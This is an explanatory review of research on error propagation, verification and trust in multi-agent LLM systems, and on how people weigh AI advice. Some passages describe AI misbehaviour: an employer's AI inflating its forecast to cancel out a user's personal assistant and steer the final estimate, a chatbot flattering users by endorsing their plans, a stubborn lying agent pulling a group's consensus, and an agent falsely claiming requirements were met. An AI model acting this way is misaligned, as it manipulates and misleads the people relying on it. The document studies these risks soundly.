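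In chains of three agents, the average score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, while factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues conclude that later agents remove errors but also lose some correct detail. However, the published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third, so the improvement could be due to differences between the models rather than the hand-offs.

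Another comparison in the same study partly separates the two. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 as the first agent and about 0.33 as the last of three, so reading earlier answers seems to have reduced its unsupported claims. Its accuracy was about 0.79 in both positions. Jamshidi and colleagues also write the score as a recurrence with a long-run level, much like the hand-off model, but they do not test how well the recurrence predicts the scores of longer chains.

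### Estimating the risk in a finished chain

Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, planted no errors. They recorded ordinary runs of four-agent systems built on small Qwen3 models, which answered mathematics, medical and general questions. Their method, IE-Prop, estimates the chance that each agent's answer is wrong:

log-odds of error = own score + (1 − q) × a + q × b

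Here *q* is the estimated chance that the sender was wrong, *a* is the effect of the exchange if the sender was right, and *b* is its effect if the sender was wrong. A small neural network estimates *a* and *b* from the text of both messages. A negative *b* means the receiver appears to have caught the sender's mistake, and a positive *a* means it appears to have overridden a correct answer. The own score comes from the receiver's uncertainty.

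Suppose the receiver's own score is −1.4, which alone would mean a 20% risk of error, and the exchange has *a* = −0.8 and *b* = 1.5. The receiver's risk is then 12% if the sender has a 10% chance of being wrong, and 31% if that chance is 60%. The method then uses the receiver's risk as *q* for the next agent in the chain.

In 46 of 54 comparisons on mathematics and medical questions, IE-Prop separated wrong final answers from right ones better than a method that read only the last agent's text. The average gain was about 0.05, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing. Carrying risk forward along the whole chain, instead of using only the previous agent's own uncertainty, raised average separation in sequential systems from 0.631 to 0.655. PropUQ-MAS, an older method that assumes a wrong sender can only increase the receiver's risk, still did better than IE-Prop in some settings with the largest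 model.

The results on correct senders are the most relevant to overridden answers. In medical chains where the previous agent had been right, IE-Prop still separated wrong receivers from right ones, with scores from 0.68 for the smallest model to 0.88 for the largest. An acting agent could use these estimates to decide which chains to run again. It could not compare them with a threshold such as 20%, because Ganguly and colleagues tested how well the method ranks answers, not whether its probabilities are calibrated.

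The quantities *a* and *b* also do not reliably measure what they represent in the formula. When Ganguly and colleagues gave the trained model labels that reversed which senders had been right and wrong, its predictions got worse in sequential systems but better in hierarchical ones. Extra training made the two quantities match their intended meanings but hardly changed how well the method predicted errors. IE-Prop may therefore help find risky answers without explaining how the errors arose.

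### Predicting the effect of a planted error

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted errors and compared each affected run with a clean one. They tested three Qwen models in six arrangements, on questions that require facts from several documents. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in the input that all the agents shared, and by about 2 to 4 points when it reached only one agent.

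Only the smaller figure mainly measures how errors travel between agents. A false statement in the shared input misleads every agent directly, like the faulty temperature log that several advisers read. When only one agent receives the false statement, the others still have the correct input and can ignore or correct what that agent tells them.

Their method, REPA, predicts how strongly the whole system will respond from measurements of its individual agents. It works in three steps:

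1. A language model scores how much the planted error changed each agent's input and output.
2. REPA estimates how much of a change in its input each agent passes on, and how changes in several agents' messages combine in the next agent's input.
3. It multiplies these effects along each path through the system and adds up the paths.

If a planted error changes the first agent's input by 0.5, and that agent passes on 60% of the change and the next agent passes on 50% of what it receives, the predicted change in the final output is 0.15.

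REPA's predicted responses had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured responses across the three models, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a regression straight from the planted error to the final output. REPA was only slightly better than the regression at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 or 0.26. It predicts how much the final text will change, not the chance that the answer is wrong.

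The ranking is still useful for finding a faulty agent. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent's function, a version of the method identified that agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the agent whose behaviour changed most. In a separate test, disabling agents lowered accuracy to about 0.17. Restoring the original instructions of the one agent that REPA selected raised it to 0.31, close to the undamaged system's 0.32.

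### How the arrangement of agents matters

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, keeping the tools, prompts and computing budget the same. It reports that teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, and teams with a coordinating agent 4.4 times. Independent agents never see one another's work, and the system simply merges their results. In the coordinated teams, the coordinator reviews the other agents' work before combining it.

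The 17.2 and 4.4 figures apply to what Kim and colleagues call trace-level errors, meaning mistakes made along the way, rather than to failed tasks. Independent teams could fail 17.2 times as often as single agents only if single agents failed less than 6% of the time, and the researchers found that extra agents stopped helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The ratio of failed tasks must therefore be well below 17.2.

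*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a theoretical limit on how often a team of agents fails when each handles an independent subtask and one surviving error ruins the result. The team's failure rate is at most one agent's failure rate on its own subtask multiplied by the number of agents. A team of five agents that are each wrong 5% of the time fails 22.6% of the time, or 4.5 times as often as one of them. But a single agent with the same skill would also fail 22.6% of the time if it did all five subtasks itself, so the higher failure rate comes from the number of subtasks, not from dividing them among agents. A coordinator that caught and repaired 70% of the errors would reduce the team's failure rate to 7.3%.

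Whether a team of agents helps depends on the task. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On a planning game in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The researchers' statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, though it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations.

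Yu and colleagues' later results also show large differences between arrangements of agents. With one model, a false fact in the shared input reduced accuracy from 0.38 to 0.08 in a mesh, where agents exchange messages widely, but only from 0.34 to 0.28 in an arrangement with rounds of feedback. A test on clean input alone would therefore have favoured the mesh, even though it was much less accurate when the input was faulty.

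### An agent that never changes its mind

When agents discuss a question over several rounds, their opinions may spread by repeated averaging. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe this with a formula that Friedkin and Johnsen developed for groups of people:

new opinion = g × starting opinion + (1 − g) × (k × current opinion + (1 − k) × average of neighbours' opinions)

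The number *g* measures stubbornness, meaning how strongly an agent holds on to its starting opinion. The number *k* is the weight the agent gives to its current opinion compared with its neighbours'.

Suppose three agents each put the chance of a breakdown at 10%, and a fourth says 90% and never changes its estimate. All four hear one another, and for the first three *g* is 0 and *k* is 0.5. After one round, the three estimates rise to 23%, enough for the maintenance agent to order an inspection. After ten rounds they reach 77%, and they eventually settle at 90%. Giving the fourth agent less weight would slow the rise but not stop it, because it is the only one that never updates.

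If the three ordinary agents are somewhat stubborn, they settle on a compromise that depends on the fourth agent's position. The figures below use *g* = 0.3.

| Position of the agent that never changes | Where the other three estimates settle |
|---|---|
| At the centre, where the others hear only it | 53% |
| In a group where everyone hears everyone | 32% |
| At the edge, heard only by the central agent | 28% for the central agent, just under 20% for the other two |

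Abedini and colleagues prove that this order holds for any group of at least three when the ordinary agents are equally open to influence. If agents divide their attention equally among their neighbours, the stubborn agent's influence shrinks towards zero as the group grows, unless that agent is at the centre. The researchers also report that the formula closely matched discussions among several families of language models, and that reducing trust in suspicious agents during the discussion limited the attacks.

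The formula does not include evidence. Opinions always stay within their starting range, so it cannot describe agents that combine their facts and reach an answer none of them held before. It also gives a stubborn liar as much influence as a stubborn agent that is right. Making every agent more stubborn would therefore have the same drawback as making them all more sceptical, because it would reduce the influence of agents that are right as well as that of liars.

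### Whether trust passes along a chain

Suppose agent A has found B right about pumps 90% of the time, and B says that C is an excellent adviser. B's accuracy about pumps doesn't show how well B judges advisers, so it doesn't justify A trusting C nearly as much as it trusts B.

Suppose 60% of the available advisers are good and right 90% of the time, while the other 40% are poor and right 50% of the time. C has told A to leave a machine alone, and A should do so only if C is right more than 80% of the time.

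| How B chooses whom to endorse | Chance that C is good | C's expected reliability | What A should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses 90% of good advisers and 10% of poor ones | 93% | 87% | leave it |
| Endorses 90% of good advisers and 60% of poor ones | 69% | 78% | inspect |
| Endorses everyone | 60% | 74% | inspect |

None of these calculations uses B's 90% record on pumps. A needs a record of how the advisers B endorsed have performed, similar to the evidence TRAVOS uses to discount reports.

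B's trust in C can also be accurate for B but wrong for A. B may be able to check C's answers against its own sensors and correct the bad ones, which A cannot do. C may be honest with B because B is a regular customer. Or B may use C only for pumps, while A needs advice about conveyor belts.

Longer chains of endorsement preserve even less information. Under the discounting rule of Jøsang's subjective logic, three links with a belief of 0.8 each leave 51% of the original belief in an adviser.

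When agent A relies on agent B, and B uses agent C's work to produce its answers, A does not need to estimate C's reliability separately, because B's record already includes any harm that C's mistakes do to B's answers. That record stops being a guide if B starts using different agents or C's developer replaces its model, and A may not learn of either change. A therefore has a reason to ask which agents contributed to an answer, even if it does not intend to judge them itself.

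### Checks between the agents

Singh and Pawar tested checks at different points in a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. They planted 346 false figures after the first agent's work, two or three per question. A simple program then compared the figures in the text with reference data.

| Checks | Planted errors that survived | Reports without planted errors | Quality score (1 to 5) |
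|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 18.6% | 4.16 |
| Once, at the end | 58.4% | 20.0% | 4.44 |
| At every hand-off | 16.2% | 68.6% | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a system's checks matters more than whether it checks at all, but their comparison does not isolate timing. The checks at the hand-offs sent corrections to the next agent, while the check at the end could detect errors but not change the report. A final check that could send the report back for repair might have done much better.

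They also recommend investing in the first check above all, because it caught 75.4% of the 346 planted errors, compared with 51.7% for the second and 10.7% for the third. These percentages include errors that were already gone from the text when a check ran. Of the errors still present, the three checks caught roughly 78%, 74% and 43%. After the first check, 70% of the planted errors were still in the next agent's text, and after the second, 25% were. Without checks, the figures at those two points were 92% and 66%. The second check therefore seems to have done at least as much to remove errors as the first, perhaps because agents did not always act on a correction the first time.

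A separate test gives better evidence that errors become harder to spot. Without access to the sources, GPT-4o flagged 72% of the errors in the first agent's output and 51% in the final report. Some of this decline probably comes from figures that later agents left out, since 39% of the planted errors disappeared by themselves in the chain without checks.

Planting every error at the start also makes early checks look more effective than they would be in a chain where errors can enter anywhere. If each of ten hand-offs introduces an error into 5% of correct messages and nothing corrects them, 40% of messages are wrong at the end. Adding one check that catches and repairs 75% of errors reduces that rate only to 38% if the check comes after the first hand-off, because nine hand-offs follow it, but to 10% if it comes after the last. Even if errors had become so hard to spot by then that the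 check caught only 43% of them, the final rate would be 23%. Checking after every hand-off reduces it to 1.6% but takes ten checks instead of one.

The best place for a check therefore depends on where errors enter and how well a check works there. Comparing a sensor reading with the sensor's log takes little effort and nearly always shows whether the sensor was misread, whereas checking a finished diagnosis may mean repeating the work. If most errors come from misread sensors, the early check is better.

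### Sending probabilities and sources with the message

Messages are easier to check when they include the source of each figure. For the factory, one agent could write to the next, "30% chance of a breakdown within a week if left alone, based on Tuesday's vibration log, not yet confirmed". The next agent can then compare the probability with its own threshold, look up the log, and notice if another adviser relied on the same log.

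Yu and colleagues retrieved relevant documents and gave them to the one agent that REPA selected. Averaged over three models, this raised accuracy by 19 percentage points compared with no retrieval and increased the amount of text processed by 16%. Giving the documents to every agent required processing nearly twice as much text as giving them to one. It was clearly more accurate with one model, slightly more accurate with another and slightly less accurate with the third.

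Agents do not always use the corrections they receive. In Singh and Pawar's chain, the checks flagged 266 errors and passed along annotated corrections. In 87 of these cases, the next agent removed the false figure without replacing it with the right one, which helps explain the lower quality score.

Less evidence supports passing probabilities along a chain. Ganguly and colleagues' gain from 0.631 to 0.655 came from an outside program that tracked risk after the agents had finished, so the agents never acted on its output. A stated probability also helps the next agent only to the extent that it is calibrated. Five agents that each pass on an inflated figure would repeat the error of arriving at 77% when the correct figure is 33%.

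### The option to abstain

An agent that can say "I don't know" doesn't have to pass a guess to the next agent. Suppose each agent in a chain of ten is right 98% of the time on nine-tenths of its cases and 68% of the time on the rest, the doubtful ones, for an average of 95%. If every agent always answers, the chain is wrong 40% of the time. If each agent stops the job whenever it meets a doubtful case, only 18% of the finished jobs are wrong, but the chain finishes just 35% of the jobs it starts.

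Abstentions compound as errors do, so in a long chain it is usually better to send a doubtful step to a person or a stronger agent than to abandon the job. If that helper is always right, the chain finishes every job and gets 17% of them wrong. The helper handles one step per job on average.

These gains depend on agents identifying the doubtful cases. If they referred one case in ten at random to the same helper, the chain would still be wrong 37% of the time. Kaddour and colleagues' coding agents would have done little better than chance at choosing which cases to refer, since their reviews barely separated successful repairs from failed ones.

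## How people judge advice that comes from AI agents

A chain of agents usually ends with a person. The factory's owner, for example, might receive the message "no inspections needed this week" and have to decide whether to accept it. The maintenance agent can question each adviser separately and compare the answers with its records, but the owner sees only the last message and cannot tell whether one agent or five contributed to it. The owner also rarely learns whether the advice was right, because once a machine has been inspected, no one can tell whether it would have broken down otherwise.

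People find it hard to estimate an adviser's reliability when they don't see the outcomes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments with helpful and unhelpful assistants. Participants who received feedback estimated that the helpful ones made fewer mistakes. In one experiment, participants without feedback still found the unhelpful assistants less persuasive and more deceptive, but their estimates of how often an assistant was wrong did not reflect how helpful it was.

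### Weight of advice

To measure how far people follow numerical advice, researchers ask for an estimate before and after it. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the owner expects 10 breakdowns next month, an AI forecasts 20, and the owner settles on 16. The owner has moved 6 of the 10 breakdowns toward the AI's forecast, so the weight is 0.6. A weight of 0 means the owner ignored the advice, and 1 means the owner adopted it. The measure becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the AI had forecast 11 and the owner had moved to 13, the weight would be 3.

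Whether 0.6 is too much or too little depends on who is more accurate. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight is

r / (1 + r)

where *r* is the average squared error of the person's own estimates divided by that of the adviser's. If the owner is typically off by 4 breakdowns and the AI by 2, *r* is 4 and the best weight is 0.8, so the owner relied on the AI too little. If the AI is typically off by 4 and the owner by 2, the best weight is 0.2, so the owner relied on it too much.

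### An employer's AI and a personal one

An employee may get a forecast from their employer's AI system and then ask a personal AI assistant for a second opinion. Liu and Sinchaisri studied this in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), using a game that 69 people played as part of a university course. Players acted as city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. In each round they made a forecast, saw advice and forecast again. All the advice was scripted, but the game attributed it to the employer's AI, a personal AI or a human expert.

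| Only adviser shown | Fitted weight | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The two columns differ because the fitted weight gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the player's first forecast. If one player moves 2 units towards advice that is 10 away, and another moves 70 towards advice that is 100 away, the average weight is 0.45 but the fitted weight is 0.70. The order of the advisers reverses between the columns, and all the differences between advisers could be due to chance. Each adviser also came with different tasks in a fixed order. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that people trust an employer's AI more than their own.

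When players saw both AIs, the fitted weights were 0.35 on their own first forecast, 0.37 on the employer's AI and 0.28 on the personal AI. A player who first forecast 100, and then saw 200 from the employer's AI and 150 from the personal one, would settle on about 151. Players also put a weight of 0.35 on their own forecast when they saw only the employer's AI. Adding the personal AI may therefore have reduced the weight they put on the employer's AI, though the tasks differed in this comparison too.

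Many players did not get a second opinion when it took effort. In some rounds, they had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's advice. They saw it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code, but in 20% with a ten-character code and the shortest limit. Over ten such rounds, 20 of the 69 players never saw it and three saw it every time.

### When the two advisers want different things

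Suppose the employer's AI aims for a final forecast of 200, perhaps because a higher forecast brings its department a larger budget. It predicts that the employee will start at 100 and the personal AI will recommend 150. With the fitted weights, it can reach its target by recommending 332, since 0.35 × 100 + 0.37 × 332 + 0.28 × 150 is about 200. The employer's AI has then already allowed for the personal AI's recommendation, which the employee may be relying on as a check.

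In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, this adjustment works perfectly only if the adviser knows whether the employee will ask for a second opinion. If the employee doesn't ask, and keeps the same ratio between the weights on the other two numbers, a recommendation of 332 leads to a forecast of about 219. If both cases are equally likely, the adviser's best recommendation is about 308, which leads to a forecast of 207 without the second opinion and 191 with it. The adviser's uncertainty therefore protects the employee only slightly, and employees who always consult the same predictable assistant don't have even that protection.

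The model assumes that people take each number at face value. In cheap-talk theory, the employee would expect exaggeration and discount it, and a forecast of 332 next to one of 150 might well make the employee suspicious. Still, an employee who averages forecasts from two advisers with different interests cannot assume that the result is neutral. Some of the disagreement may exist only because one adviser is trying to cancel out the other's influence.

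The same technique can help the user if the adviser uses it to move them toward the truth. In one part of the game, the personal AI overstated or understated the answer, and the employer's AI shifted its own answer by the same amount in the opposite direction without telling the players. The players' average error was 24.9, compared with 30.3 when the employer's AI made no such adjustment, though the difference could be due to chance. Some error remained because players still gave some weight to their own first forecasts.

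### Stated trust and reliance

People can say they trust one adviser more than another without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no discussion. The experiment involved 572 people, including the human advisers.

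Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a normal curve, the AI's average rating was higher than about 82% of the human advisers' ratings. But donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. The data are also consistent with AI advice reducing donations by up to about £10 compared with no advice.

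Stated trust did not match reliance in this study, but that does not show that trust has no effect on reliance. Advice can change what people do only if it differs from what they already intended, and the AI endorsed the participant's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When advisers suggested an amount, the average was £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for people. Greater trust in the AI was therefore unlikely to change donations much.

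The AI's agreement was also poor evidence that a participant's plan was good. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When talking with participants, it suggested giving far less, apparently because it adapted to their views. Participants who thought an adviser agreed with them tended to find it less manipulative, which would make a flattering adviser harder to detect.

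People can also rely more on a source they trust less. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they trusted teaching staff more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because of social barriers to asking a person. A survey about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing how people use advice.

### Sharing a conclusion or sharing reasons

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* tested whether people prefer an AI adviser that reaches a conclusion they like for reasons they reject, or one that starts from their values and reaches the opposite conclusion. The 121 participants completed a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma, and participants chose which one they would ask about a similar decision.

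| Adviser | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Participant's values, opposite conclusion | 40% |
| Participant's values, same conclusion | 31% |
| Different values, same conclusion | 29% |

People may like advice that challenges their conclusion in terms they accept, but the researchers inferred each participant's favoured conclusion from the questionnaire. A participant who valued friendship might still have wanted to stay at home and prepare, and would then have chosen the first adviser because it agreed with them.

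The preference disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates, without seeing what the advisers would say. Participants could now also refuse all three advisers, and did so in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for review and 38% when it would act for them. The first and last figures come from the same six tasks, so the type of task does not explain the difference between them. Participants would consult many advisers that they would not allow to act for them, which matches the distinction between trust in advice and permission to act. All of these choices were hypothetical.

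### What displayed confidence does

A confidence label can help a user decide which advice to follow, but it can also make the user's decisions worse. Suppose a user is right 60% of the time when deciding alone, and an adviser is right 70% of the time. The adviser labels half of its answers "high confidence" and half "low confidence". The user follows the high-confidence answers and ignores the low-confidence ones.

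| Adviser's accuracy on "high" answers | Adviser's accuracy on "low" answers | Owner's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 75% |
| 70% | 70% | 65% |
| 50% | 90% | 55% |

Always following the adviser would give 70%. The labels therefore help in the first row, but in the second they lead the owner to reject good advice for no reason. In the third row, the owner does worse than with no adviser.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found a similar pattern among 184 people who solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. The researchers scripted the suggestions so that half were right, and labelled each as high, medium or low confidence. On the eight puzzles where the label fitted the suggestion (high confidence for a right one or low confidence for a wrong one), participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. On the seven where the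 label was misleading, it rose by only 2 points. People tended to accept wrong suggestions labelled high confidence and reject right ones labelled low confidence.

These figures probably overstate what calibration alone would achieve. In the eight puzzles with fitting labels, the labels showed exactly which suggestions were right, so they were informative as well as calibrated. The experiment also does not show whether people would have done better without labels, because every suggestion had one.

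Confidence labels are especially risky at the end of a chain of agents, because the last agent may report confidence only in its own step. An owner who sees "80% confident" on the last message cannot tell whether the figure also covers the earlier steps.

### Several AI advisers at once

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from one, three or five AIs. Participants predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations.

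People made better decisions with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, for example, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Having five advisers didn't improve decisions further. The table shows how people responded to panels of three when they had first disagreed with the majority.

| Task | Switched to a unanimous panel | Switched to a 2–1 majority | Kept a right answer when a unanimous panel was wrong | Kept a right answer when a 2–1 majority was wrong |
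|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

With five advisers, a single dissent reduced switching from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task. When the panel split three to two, advice did not improve accuracy on any task.

Tsuchiya and Baba describe the response to unanimous panels as overreliance, but people also corrected more of their own mistakes when the panel was unanimous. Unanimous advice deserves some extra weight unless the advisers all share the same errors. The models on these panels had all learned from the same 500 cases, which a user who sees only the votes would not know.

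People may also notice agreement more than disagreement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an AI that combined separate predictions from different kinds of input. People followed the advice more often when they were shown that these predictions agreed, but showing them disagreement had no effect, even though it contained information about when the AI was wrong. This may be because the display did not explain what disagreement meant.

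### Showing the steps behind an answer

There is little direct evidence on how people respond when they can see the chain of agents behind an answer. The closest experiments show users the steps a system took, but do not test whether users can judge what each of several agents contributed.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three such studies, each with 12 people. In the first, participants used a web-browsing agent that listed its actions with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Participants could inspect the steps and intervene, but ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

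The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. In the last study, participants judged four finished answers with this display and four with the original one. They judged 77% correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference of two answers out of 48. With the new display, they took 230 seconds on average to identify a wrong answer, compared with 271 with the old one. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. Some of this extra confidence may have come from the green tick that the new display put beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false.

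Participants also struggled to judge what the agent had left out. They could check a price on a screenshot, but not whether the agent had missed a better source. People reading a display of several agents' messages would have the same difficulty.

People who build or use multi-agent systems want to see more of how those systems work. In interviews for *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (2025), users linked transparency with trust and with finding errors or data leaks. Builders interviewed for *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) wanted step-by-step traces to find out why something had gone wrong. The interviews don't show whether seeing more of how the systems work would improve people's decisions.

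A user might get more from a record of the evidence for each claim than from a full list of steps. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) presents a system that attaches to each claim a record of its source, evidence and route between agents. In five-stage chains, this led to fewer unsupported additions than passing on text alone. The test did not measure whether people judged the claims better. The user would also have to trust the record. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such systems, found that the systems' published descriptions did not establish a guarantee that tampering with a record would be detectable.
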